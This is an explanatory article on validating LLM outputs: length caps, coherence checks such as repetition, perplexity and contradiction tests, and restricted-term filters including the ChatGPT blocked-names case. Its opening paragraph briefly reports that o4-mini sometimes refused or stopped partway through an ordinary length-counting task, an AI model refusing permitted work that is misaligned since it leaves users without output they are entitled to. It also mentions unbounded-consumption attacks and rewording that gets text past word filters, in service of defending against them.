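On open-ended English texts of 1 to 1,000 words, CAPEL raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact length matches from 1.9% to 94.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini improved only from 41.6% to 51.2%, and its average deviation grew from 4% to 48% of the target length. The model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers, perhaps because CAPEL's countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

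The method worked less well on more demanding tasks. On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied instructions with exact word counts, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 9.7% to 74.9%, but another model's quality score for its answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06. Xie and Lee then had the model write a free draft first and rewrite it with the countdown in the same response. Exact matches dropped to 66.9%, but quality rose to 5.33, higher than with an ordinary prompt. This suggests that writing and counting at the same time caused much of the loss.

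Exact counts matter for a few uses, such as a headline that has to fill a fixed space. Most length rules in a validation loop only set a maximum, and for those it is simpler to ask the model for somewhat less than the limit and check the length in code.

### What a length limit does for safety

The clearest benefit of a length limit is that it caps the cost of each response. Developers can't predict that cost when a model's output length varies widely for the same prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked each model for the same text five times. Asked for a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, with a standard deviation of 326. LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts, had a standard deviation as high as 103% of its average length.

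With a cap of 200 tokens and a retry budget of three drafts, the clinic's loop can write at most 600 tokens per reminder. Without a cap, an attacker could make a public chatbot write enormous answers until the service slowed down or the bill became unaffordable. OWASP's 2025 list of risks calls this problem "unbounded consumption". A cap on each response is only a partial defence, since the attacker can send more requests. The developer also has to limit the number and length of each user's requests.

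A short text also has less room for unwanted content. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a harmful statement, independently of the others. A three-sentence message then has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-sentence answer about 26%. Real sentences aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may get every sentence wrong. The calculation also leaves out harm from missing information, which becomes more likely as the limit gets tighter.

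*MA-Bench* measured how much useful content a length limit can remove. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the briefs, and about 60% of the failures to meet a positive requirement were outright omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. Medical advice could omit when to call an ambulance, and a maximum-length check would not catch this, because leaving out the warning makes the text more likely to pass.

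Nor does length reveal whether the remaining sentences are true, which is why the clinic's reminder with the wrong date passed.

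## Coherence checks

Software has no single way to measure coherence, so developers use the term "coherence check" for at least seven different tests. From least to most computation, these range from confirming that the draft contains some text, which takes microseconds, to using another language model to assess whether the draft makes sense.

### Empty, malformed and wrong-language text

A check for empty text strips out spaces and line breaks and counts the remaining characters. A minimum of 20 characters would also catch a draft containing only "Sure!" A check for malformed text depends on the expected format. If the clinic's model returns JSON, a common format for labelled fields, the software tries to parse the draft and rejects it if parsing fails. In plain text, it can search for leftover placeholders such as "[PATIENT NAME]". These checks don't detect nonsense in the right format.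 They also reject a usable draft if the model writes "Here is the reminder:" before valid JSON.

A language check tests whether the draft is in the language the user expects. Counting the letters from each alphabet is enough to tell Russian from English. Spanish and English share most of their letters, so the software needs a small classifier trained on short letter sequences. The developer might have the software reject a draft if the classifier gives the expected language a probability below 0.8. Short messages are hard to classify because a text like "Maria, Hill Street Clinic, 9:20" contains almost no evidence of its language.

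### Repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The repetition ratio is the share of n-grams that have already occurred earlier in the text:

```
repetition ratio = 1 − (different n-grams / all n-grams)
```

The clinic's looping draft has 11 words about the appointment, followed by "Please arrive ten minutes early" three times. That makes 26 words and 23 four-word sequences, of which 16 are different. The ratio is 1 − 16/23, or about 30%. If the sentence appeared once, the ratio would be zero, so a limit of 10% would separate the two versions.

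The ratio depends on the length of the text as well as on the loop. If the same three sentences followed 200 words of varied text, only 7 of 212 sequences would be repeats, and the ratio would drop to 3%. Researchers who study loops therefore look for a repeated block. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines why small open models fail to escape loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write out long workings before they answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove loops from Gemma 4 by editing the model, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses a detector to collect examples of repetition for analysis.

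| Source | Rule for a loop |
|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | At least 4 tokens, 5 or more times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens |
| *Rewriting or Reweighting?* | The same 10 tokens at least 3 times within 100 tokens, equally spaced |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 5 to 40 tokens, 3 or more times at the end of the text, or 4 consecutive lines with the same content |
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30 tokens at least 20 times |

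Only the rule from Lazaridis and colleagues would catch the clinic's draft. The others suit much longer texts.

Loops still occur in recent models, especially in lists and structured data. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations, it looped in seven of eight attempts. One list was mostly correct for 47 entries and then repeated "Volans" for the remaining 41. Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and none in its prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose outputs.

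Temperature also affects looping. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems from an American school mathematics contest. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. An unchanged retry at temperature zero would probably produce the same loop, so it makes sense to raise the temperature for the next draft.

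Lazaridis and colleagues also compared two repetition detectors with human reviewers, who labelled 44 of 81 outputs repetitive. The researchers' own detector caught 36 of the 44 and wrongly flagged five others. It missed repeated blocks longer than 40 tokens and blocks that changed slightly each time. A detector from Antidoom, a training method for reducing loops, caught 26 and wrongly flagged one. On 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and the researchers' detector flagged 74, so developers can't assume that a rule tuned on one model will suit another.

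Legitimate text often contains repetition. If a patient asks for the clinic's opening hours, the model might write "Monday from 9 to 5. Tuesday from 9 to 5", and so on to Friday. The clinic's rule against repeating a four-word sequence would reject this correct answer because "from 9 to 5" occurs five times. The rule would also reject a poem with a refrain.

Experiments with repetition penalties, which make a model less likely to repeat text, show the same problem in technical text. Chen and Wang found that one such penalty lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. In the Gemma 4 experiments, a strong penalty made a model replace a standard programming command, `writeln!`, with `writable!`, which doesn't exist. A check can avoid some of these errors by tolerating repetition in code, tables and lists, but loops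 are also most common there.

Counting identical sequences cannot detect a model that keeps making the same point in new words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes such loops in reasoning models and notes that methods designed for repeated n-grams miss them. Some outputs from the larger Gemma 4 models looped this way until they ran out of tokens, with variations on "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over".

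### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

```
perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)
```

For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Random words have a very high perplexity. To set a threshold, a developer can score a sample of good messages and reject any draft that scores higher than 99% of them. The software needs the token probabilities, which can come from the model that wrote the draft or from a smaller one that processes the finished text.

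An upper limit on perplexity doesn't catch loops, because repeated text becomes more and more predictable. Chen and Wang gave eleven models sentences repeated up to 200 times. After 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, every token in half the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9, so the perplexity of those repetitions was at most 1.11. A minimum perplexity would catch loops, but would also reject a well-known poem or a standard legal notice that the model can predict almost word for word.

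Technical text tends to exceed the upper perplexity limit. A booking reference such as "HX7-49Q" is close to random, so the model assigns each token a low probability even if the reference is correct. Rare drug names and unusual surnames raise perplexity for the same reason.

### Why fluent falsehoods pass

A false sentence can still be probable. The clinic's reminder with the wrong date has about 40 tokens, and a scoring model without access to the booking has no basis for giving "Thursday" a higher probability than "Tuesday". Even if the model had the booking and gave "Tuesday" a probability 100 times lower, that word would raise perplexity by only 12%, because perplexity averages over the whole message. A check on the least probable single token would be more sensitive, but it would also flag correct but improbable words such as the patient's name.

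*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds no correlation between perplexity and FactScore, a measure of how many of a text's claims are correct, on scientific topics from Wikipedia. Models trained with a privacy method that limits memorisation often wrote text with lower perplexity than ordinary models did, but got more facts wrong.

Measuring the model's certainty about the answer itself works better, but still misses many errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a different setting, such as after a message from a child with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong. Many correct answers scored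 below it. The study tested open models from 2024, and those trained to follow instructions tended to have higher certainty scores on their errors.

### Similarity between question and answer

A similarity check is meant to catch an answer unrelated to the question. The software converts both texts into lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the simplest version, each number records whether a word occurs. The similarity is then the number of distinct words the texts share, divided by the square root of the product of their distinct word counts.

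Suppose a patient asks "Can I eat before my blood test?" and the clinic requires a similarity of at least 0.5.

| Answer | Shared words | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat before a blood test. | 4 | 0.62 | Passes |
| Never eat before a blood test. | 4 | 0.62 | Passes |
| No, fast from midnight. | 0 | 0 | Fails |

A check that uses embeddings, like the railway assistant's, would probably pass the third answer because fasting is related to eating, but it would probably still pass both contradictory answers.

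No single threshold suits every use. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 to decide whether two sentences are essentially the same. A good answer usually adds words that weren't in the question, so the same threshold would reject most good answers.

### Contradictions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. *LegalWiz* (2025) lists three possible results: entailment, neutrality and contradiction. An inference model takes two sentences and gives a probability for each result. A coherence check might reject a draft if the probability of contradiction exceeds 0.5 for any pair. Long texts require many comparisons, since ten sentences form 45 pairs and 38 sentences form 703.

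Comparing sentences in pairs also misses contradictions that depend on a third sentence. Suppose the clinic's model writes "Don't eat for eight hours before your test. The test is at 9:00. Have breakfast at 7:00." Any two of these sentences are compatible, but a patient can't follow all three. *eTracer* (2026) tests a system that uses the surrounding context. The system recognised 10 of 12 natural contradictions that needed context and eight of 12 that were clear from the sentences alone. A comparison system recognised none of those that needed context. The test is too small to give a reliable error rate.

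A language model can check a whole text for contradictions at once. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the locations of fictional places and asked them either to work out a relation or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The reasoning models did much better than the others, but short puzzles are easier than ordinary documents. *LegalWiz* reports that GPT-4 struggled to detect subtle contradictions in long documents and that trained human annotators also missed many.

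Asking the model again works best if the check can identify the conflicting sentences. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Llama model list the inconsistent sentences in a document, removed those sentences and repeated the request until the model found no more. A final call then filtered the list. This method identified the inconsistent sentences more reliably than other prompting methods. No method was clearly best at the simpler task of detecting whether a document contained any contradiction, which is the result the clinic uses to decide whether to send the message.

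### Asking a model whether the text makes sense

The broadest check gives a language model the draft and a question such as "Is this message clear and consistent?" The draft may pass if the model answers "yes" or gives it a score of at least four out of five. The model can detect that breakfast at 7:00 conflicts with a fast, but it can also miss the conflict or flag a good message. The problems this check detects depend on the wording of the question, even if the developer calls it a coherence check.

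*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the name "coherence check" can be misleading. The paper introduces a test for models that evaluate other models' conversations. Each item consists of two conversations about the same document, one of which contains a deliberate flaw in a single turn. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and ran three layers of checks. The "coherence" layer examines only the plan for each pair, before GPT-5.5 writes either conversation. It looks for plans that could not work, such as one that requires an ambiguous question from a user who always asks precise ones.

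The table shows how many pairs remained after each step. It gives separate figures for two of the seven flaws, the assistant contradicting itself and the assistant giving a disorganised answer.

| Step | All pairs | Self-contradiction | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,200 | 132 | 174 |
| Coherence of the plan | 1,194 | 131 | 174 |
| Conversation follows the plan | 1,031 | 117 | 44 |
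| Document supports the claims | 821 | 96 | 34 |
| Judges disagree about the pair | 703 | 94 | 34 |
| Human review of a sample | 686 | 92 | 33 |
| Removal of the hardest 5% | 652 | 88 | 30 |

The coherence layer removed only one of the 132 self-contradiction pairs because it did not check for contradictions. Those pairs were meant to contain contradictions, so rejecting contradictory conversations would have discarded the material the test needed. The three automatic layers left 821 pairs, and Tang and colleagues later removed another 169 to make the test more informative and its labels more reliable.

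The disorganised answers, which contain correct facts in a confusing order, are more relevant to whether models can recognise incoherent writing. The second layer rejected 130 of these pairs, mostly because GPT-5.5 judged the disorganised answer to be clear enough. The remaining pairs were among the hardest for the 21 models tested, while invented facts were among the easiest because a judge could compare them with the source document. In a clinic, a model judge might therefore catch an invented opening time more easily than an important instruction buried in the middle of a message.

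### Checking each sentence as the model writes

Model-based checks are too expensive for some developers to run on every sentence. *Once-More* uses a score based on perplexity to choose which ones to check. Gao, Ng and Wang (2026), in *Once-More*, divide the output into units, normally sentences in prose, and process each one as follows:

1. The model writes a unit, and the software scores its uncertainty.
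2. If the score is below a threshold, the software accepts the unit without further checks. The threshold sends roughly the most uncertain 25% of units to a verifier, which in the main tests is the same model with a different prompt.
3. If the verifier accepts the unit, the software saves a checkpoint. If not, it returns to an earlier checkpoint and adds the verifier's feedback to the prompt.
4. The software lowers the probability of the tokens in the rejected unit, especially the uncertain ones, and the model tries again.

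After an ordinary re-ask, the model may acknowledge the feedback and then make the same mistake. Lowering the probabilities of the rejected tokens addresses this, but the software has to lower them at nearby positions too. When it lowered each token's probability only at its original position, the model sometimes wrote "Got it!" and then repeated the rejected sentence, shifted two or three tokens later.

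Gao and colleagues compared the method with an unchecked model and two ways of revising finished drafts. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer up to three times. CRITIC adds outside evidence. In this comparison, it used web searches for the science questions but had no outside evidence for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B, an open model, with its reasoning mode off.

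| Method | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveBench (reasoning) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.7 | 18.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| Self-Refine | 28.8 | 23.3 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| CRITIC | 28.8 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Once-More | 36.7 | 26.7 | 52.5 | 55.6 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the ten-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to three more correct answers. The gains on the other tests make chance a less likely explanation. However, CRITIC scored higher than Once-More on GPQA with the 4-billion-parameter model, and S3c-MATH, a specially trained model, beat Once-More on one set of school mathematics problems.

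Checking early seems to explain much of the improvement. With units of one to four sentences, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34% to 37%, but with units of 128 sentences it fell to 26.7%, the same as without correction. The verifier's quality also mattered. Qwen3-4B solved 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems when it checked its own work and 33.3% when the 14-billion-parameter model did the checking.

The published formula for the uncertainty score can give a higher score when the model is more certain, because it averages over the five most probable tokens at each position, whether or not the model chose them. If each has a probability of 0.2, the score is 5. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other four share the rest, the score is about 120. The formula works as described only when it uses the single most probable token, which gave similar accuracy in the researchers' tests.

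Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct uncertainty score would let some confident errors through, because the verifier does not check units that score below the threshold. After four rejections in a row, the algorithm also keeps the next attempt, whether or not it passes the check. That is reasonable for a mathematics test, where any answer is better than none, but the clinic would need to send its fallback message instead.

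## Restricted-term filters

A restricted-term filter searches a draft for words, phrases or patterns on a list and fails the draft if it finds one. It needs no language model or probability threshold, so it is faster than most coherence checks and its results are easier to explain. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a built-in filter in Amazon Bedrock that looks for exact matches in both prompts and responses. Developers can turn on a profanity list that AWS maintains and add their own terms, such as competitors' names.

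### From draft to verdict

Suppose the clinic bans "mg" and the model writes "Take 500 ㎎ tonight", with the unit as a single character. The software processes the draft in five steps:

1. It normalises the text by changing capitals to lower case, replacing variant characters with standard ones and turning line breaks into ordinary spaces. The character "㎎" becomes the two letters "mg".
2. It splits the text into the words "take", "500", "mg" and "tonight".
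3. It compares the words, and any short phrases they form, with the list. Here it finds "mg".
4. It applies exceptions, which are phrases the developer has allowed even though they contain a banned term.
5. It returns a verdict, the matching term and its position.

An exception should cancel only the match inside the allowed phrase. If the clinic allows "This message is not a diagnosis", a draft with that sentence and a diagnosis further down should still fail. The match's position helps the model find the fault during a re-ask, but normalisation can shift it. For example, "㎎" is one character in the draft and two in the normalised text, so software that masks banned words has to track where each normalised character came from in the draft.

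Products differ in how they match restricted terms and report matches. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* says that Bedrock's result includes the matching term and the action taken, but not the term's position. *Denied words*, the manual for a chatbot platform, describes a filter that ignores capitalization and punctuation. If a developer bans "crypto", the filter matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "Cryptography".

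Some filters also catch misspellings. By default, the ban list from Guardrails AI matches text that differs from a banned term by one character, so a ban on "diabetes" would also catch "diabtes". But a ban on "dose" would also catch "nose", and the clinic couldn't mention a nose spray. The filter also ignores spaces, which lets it catch the codename "athena" written as "A T H E N A" but also makes it find "dose" in "if you do see the nurse".

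### Four ways to match

Substring matching finds a term anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, while whole-word matching finds it only where it stands alone. Stemmed matching first reduces each word to a root, so "doses" and "dosing" both count as "dose". A regular expression is a pattern that can describe many strings.

Suppose the clinic wants to block instructions about how much medicine to take, and lists "pill", "dose" and "mg". For the regular expression, it uses a pattern that requires a number before the term:

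```
\b(\d+|one|two|three) ?(pills?|doses?|mg)\b
```

| Sentence | Acceptable? | Substring | Whole word | Stemmed | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two doses tonight. | No | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Take 500mg before bed. | No | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Take two of the white ones. | No | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bring a pillow for the scan. | Yes | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
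| Reception can't advise on your dose. | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| Hits | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False accepts | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| False rejects | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whole-word matching blocks only one sentence, a harmless one. It misses "doses" because of the final "s" and "500mg" because there is no space before the unit. The regular expression does best, but only because its author wrote it with these sentences in mind. It would allow "Double your dose" and block "Never take two doses at once".

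The best method also depends on the language. German joins words together, so a whole-word ban on "Dosis" would miss "Tagesdosis", the word for a daily dose.

### Searching for thousands of terms at once

AWS lets developers ban up to 10,000 phrases of at most three words each. Checking every phrase at every position in a 300-character reminder would take up to three million comparisons.

The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, finds every term in a single pass. Margaret Corasick had written a program for Bell Labs that searched for each keyword separately, and one user's search hit a $600 spending limit before it finished. Alfred Aho suggested a method that reduced the cost of that search to $25.

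The software first combines the list into a tree of letters, in which terms with the same beginning share a branch. At each point in the tree, it also stores a link to follow when the next letter doesn't match any branch. The link leads to the longest ending of the letters matched so far that also begins a listed term.

Suppose the list contains "pandemic" and "demon", and the text contains "pandemonium". The software follows the branch for "pandemic" as far as "pandem", but the next letter is "o" instead of "i". The last three letters matched, "dem", are also the beginning of "demon", so the software jumps to that point in the "demon" branch. It follows the branch through "o" and "n" and reports "demon", without rereading any letters.

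Each new character lengthens the current partial match by at most one character, and each jump shortens it by at least one, so there can't be more jumps than characters. A 300-character reminder therefore needs at most about 600 moves, however long the list of restricted terms is. Reporting the matches takes a little more time.

The algorithm finds substrings, so it will match "demon" inside "pandemonium". To match only whole words, the software also has to check the characters on either side of each match.

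### Innocent words and names

Programmers call this kind of false reject the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996, a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL prevented residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a vulgar word. In 2004, a Scottish man had trouble with his work email because his job title included "specialist", which contains "Cialis", the name of an impotence drug. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium said it would rename a fictional god, mainly because automatic filters had found a racial slur inside the name.

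Automatic replacement can make such errors harder to notice. In 2001, Yahoo Mail replaced "eval", a programming command that could be dangerous in an email, with "review". As a result, "medieval" became "medireview" in ordinary messages.

Software documentation sometimes contains the same mistake. A sample configuration for LLM Guard, Protect AI's guardrails toolkit, uses substring matching to ban a list of financial companies from prompts. The list includes "Citi" and "Fidelity", so the filter would also block prompts containing "cities" or "infidelity". A comma is missing between "Chase" and "M1 Finance", so Python joins them into "ChaseM1 Finance" and the filter would allow a question about M1 Finance. LLM Guard also offers whole-word matching, which would fix the false matches but not the missing comma.

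Whole-word matching cannot help when a harmless word is spelled the same as a banned one. In January 2021, Facebook apologised for penalising people who mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon. Developers can add exceptions for names like this, but they usually do so only after someone complains.

Many words on restricted-term lists are ordinary in news, law or medicine. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of news text containing words that often appear on these lists. The example for "abortion" is a calm remark about Christians living in countries where it is legal, while the one for "raped" expresses a wish that a group of criminals be raped. A word filter would treat the two texts alike.

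### Using a word and mentioning it

A text may also contain a banned term in a warning. The clinic's regular expression would reject "Never take two doses at once", even though it is good advice.

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "vaccines alter your DNA" uses the phrase to make a claim, while someone who writes "the claim that vaccines alter your DNA is wrong" mentions it to reject that claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, examined 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies that opposed them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. A banned phrase of two or three words could therefore easily match both the harmful statement and its rebuttal.

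Language models of that period also confused use with mention. GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When Gligorić and colleagues asked it to detect hate speech or misinformation directly, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified earlier and 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A word list can't use such an explanation, although a developer could add an exception for phrases such as "the claim that".

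Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, which screens chat on the live-streaming site Twitch, and found many false rejects of this kind. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear. The researchers chose 20 sensitive fragments from a collection of offensive posts and had GPT-4o write inoffensive statements around them, some of them educational. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The test shows that context had little effect on AutoMod's decisions, but it doesn't measure how often real viewers write such messages.

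### Harmful text with no listed word

The same audit found that false accepts were an even larger problem. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught 6% and 7%. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the messages AutoMod missed, and found none in 89.8% of them.

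The researchers then replaced the name of the targeted group in 110 of the missed messages with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning, so it isn't just a word list, but in this test changing only the group's name to a slur was enough to get a message blocked. They also sent 100 hateful messages alone, then mixed with 100 harmless ones. AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times, which suggests that it assessed each message separately from the rest of the conversation.

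In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied two word lists and two trained classifiers that developers use to filter training data. All four let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets and another for call girls. They also let through 2,948 sentences that a more recent safety model classified as toxic or demeaning. That model also makes mistakes, so some of these sentences may be harmless.

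Paraphrases get through for the same reason, and so does dosage advice in Polish if the list is in English. People can usually get a text past a list by deliberately rewording it.

Term lists are most reliable when the string itself is the problem. If a company wants to keep the codename of an unreleased product out of its chatbot's answers, any answer containing the codename is a violation, and a filter can catch every occurrence in the spellings it recognises.

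### Whose words a list removes

False rejects can affect some groups much more than others. The best-known evidence comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the restricted-term filter, which had reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

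They also estimated the variety of English on each page, using a model trained on tweets from known locations.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

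These figures are for web pages and would be different for an output filter. A web page has many more words than a chatbot's reply, so it is more likely to contain a listed word. A chatbot also tends to write standard English unless a user asks for something else. But the same list would block many proper answers about sexual health, so people who ask about it would receive the fallback more often than other users.

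Stranisci and colleagues retested the list used for C4 on sentences from a 2024 collection of web pages. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged only 0.4% of the same sentences.

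These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they show which groups the C4 list flagged most often compared with the other filters, but not how often it would flag an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The list contains mostly sexual vocabulary, so the figure for Central Americans may partly reflect the amount of sexual advertising in the sample.

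The results depend on which terms the list contains. The other word list, which contains racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%). The researchers attribute this to the list having no terms related to transgender people.

Two students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One of these described film or stage characters, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary text is probably lower. The students disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

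Blocklists can also protect groups unequally, because they help most against abuse that relies on a few well-known slurs. On Twitch, some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod. Most of them contained specific slurs, so Shukla and colleagues concluded that a separate blocklist had removed them. The share that disappeared was 54.8% for hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, 22% for those about race, ethnicity and religion, 6.1% for those about disability and 1.5% for misogynistic ones. Part of the difference may arise because some of the datasets contain more slurs than others.

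### Blocked names in ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, for The Independent, that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. Users had to start a new conversation to continue. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT sometimes wrote part of an answer, which then vanished.

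*3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API did not have this problem, so the block was part of the ChatGPT application, not the model. Another article in the AI Incident Database describes it as a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

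The filter may have been a response to complaints about false statements, as Hood's case suggests. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he was found guilty in an Australian bribery case. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to his lawyers, he had alerted the authorities to the bribes and was never charged. Hood, by then a mayor, considered suing OpenAI for defamation, and Willison writes that they settled out of court. Several of the other names also belonged to people who had complained about false statements.

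OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name. The company declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. The Deccan Herald reported that the other names still stopped the chatbot after the correction.

The filter prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false claim with Hood's name in it, but it also blocked true statements about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood. 404 Media found that the names of Turley and Zittrain, both law professors, ended a chat even when they came up mid-conversation. A student who asked for a summary of an article that quoted either of them could have lost the whole session. The filter would also have missed a false claim that referred to Hood only as "the mayor who took bribes".

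The fallback made the problem worse. ChatGPT could have removed the sentence with the name, or explained that it did not discuss that person, and let the conversation continue. The error message gave no reason, and some users turned to conspiracy theories to explain it.

### Going back to the banned phrase

If a draft fails because of one phrase, regenerating the whole text discards a lot of good writing. A re-ask may not help, because telling a model to avoid a word can make the word more likely. In backtracking, a local form of regeneration, the software monitors the text while the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the software returns to the start of the phrase and has the model continue differently. A simple text match is enough to trigger this, while the verifier in *Once-More* also sends the model back but must first judge a whole sentence or similar unit.

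In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a restricted-term filter to remove clichés. Language models overuse certain words and names in fiction. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing.

The software records the model's probabilities for each token. When it detects a banned phrase, it deletes the text back to the first token of that phrase and lowers that token's probability:

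```
new probability = old probability × 10^(−10 × s)
```

The developer sets *s*, the strength of the ban, between 0 and 1. At 0 the probability doesn't change, and at 1 it falls by a factor of ten billion. Before drawing again, the software discards every token much less probable than the best remaining candidate, so that the replacement makes sense.

A weak ban still lets the model use the word when nothing else fits. In the paper's example, the list includes "tapestry", and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. The software keeps only candidates with at least a tenth of the highest probability. "Mural" has about a twentieth, so only "Tapestry" remains. The software then allows the banned word at that position, because otherwise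 it would go back repeatedly. With *s* at 0.3, "Tapestry" would drop to 0.00099, and "Mural" would remain a candidate. If there were no other candidates, the model would choose "Mural" about one time in three.

At full strength, the system removed every listed phrase from Gemma's stories, with lists of up to 8,000 entries. A language model grader scored these stories slightly higher than unfiltered ones. Blocking the first token of every phrase instead cut the score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. With the strength *s* lowered to 0.4, backtracking still removed about 90% of the phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the user asked for them. It also works with regular expressions, and eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" sentences from another model's output.

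The main drawback is slower generation. With 1,000 banned phrases, the system produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so the same text took about three times as long. With 8,000 phrases, it produced 96% fewer and took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures because their software checked the text only after each chunk and few applications need such long lists. The clinic has only a handful of banned terms, and its system would rarely need to go back.

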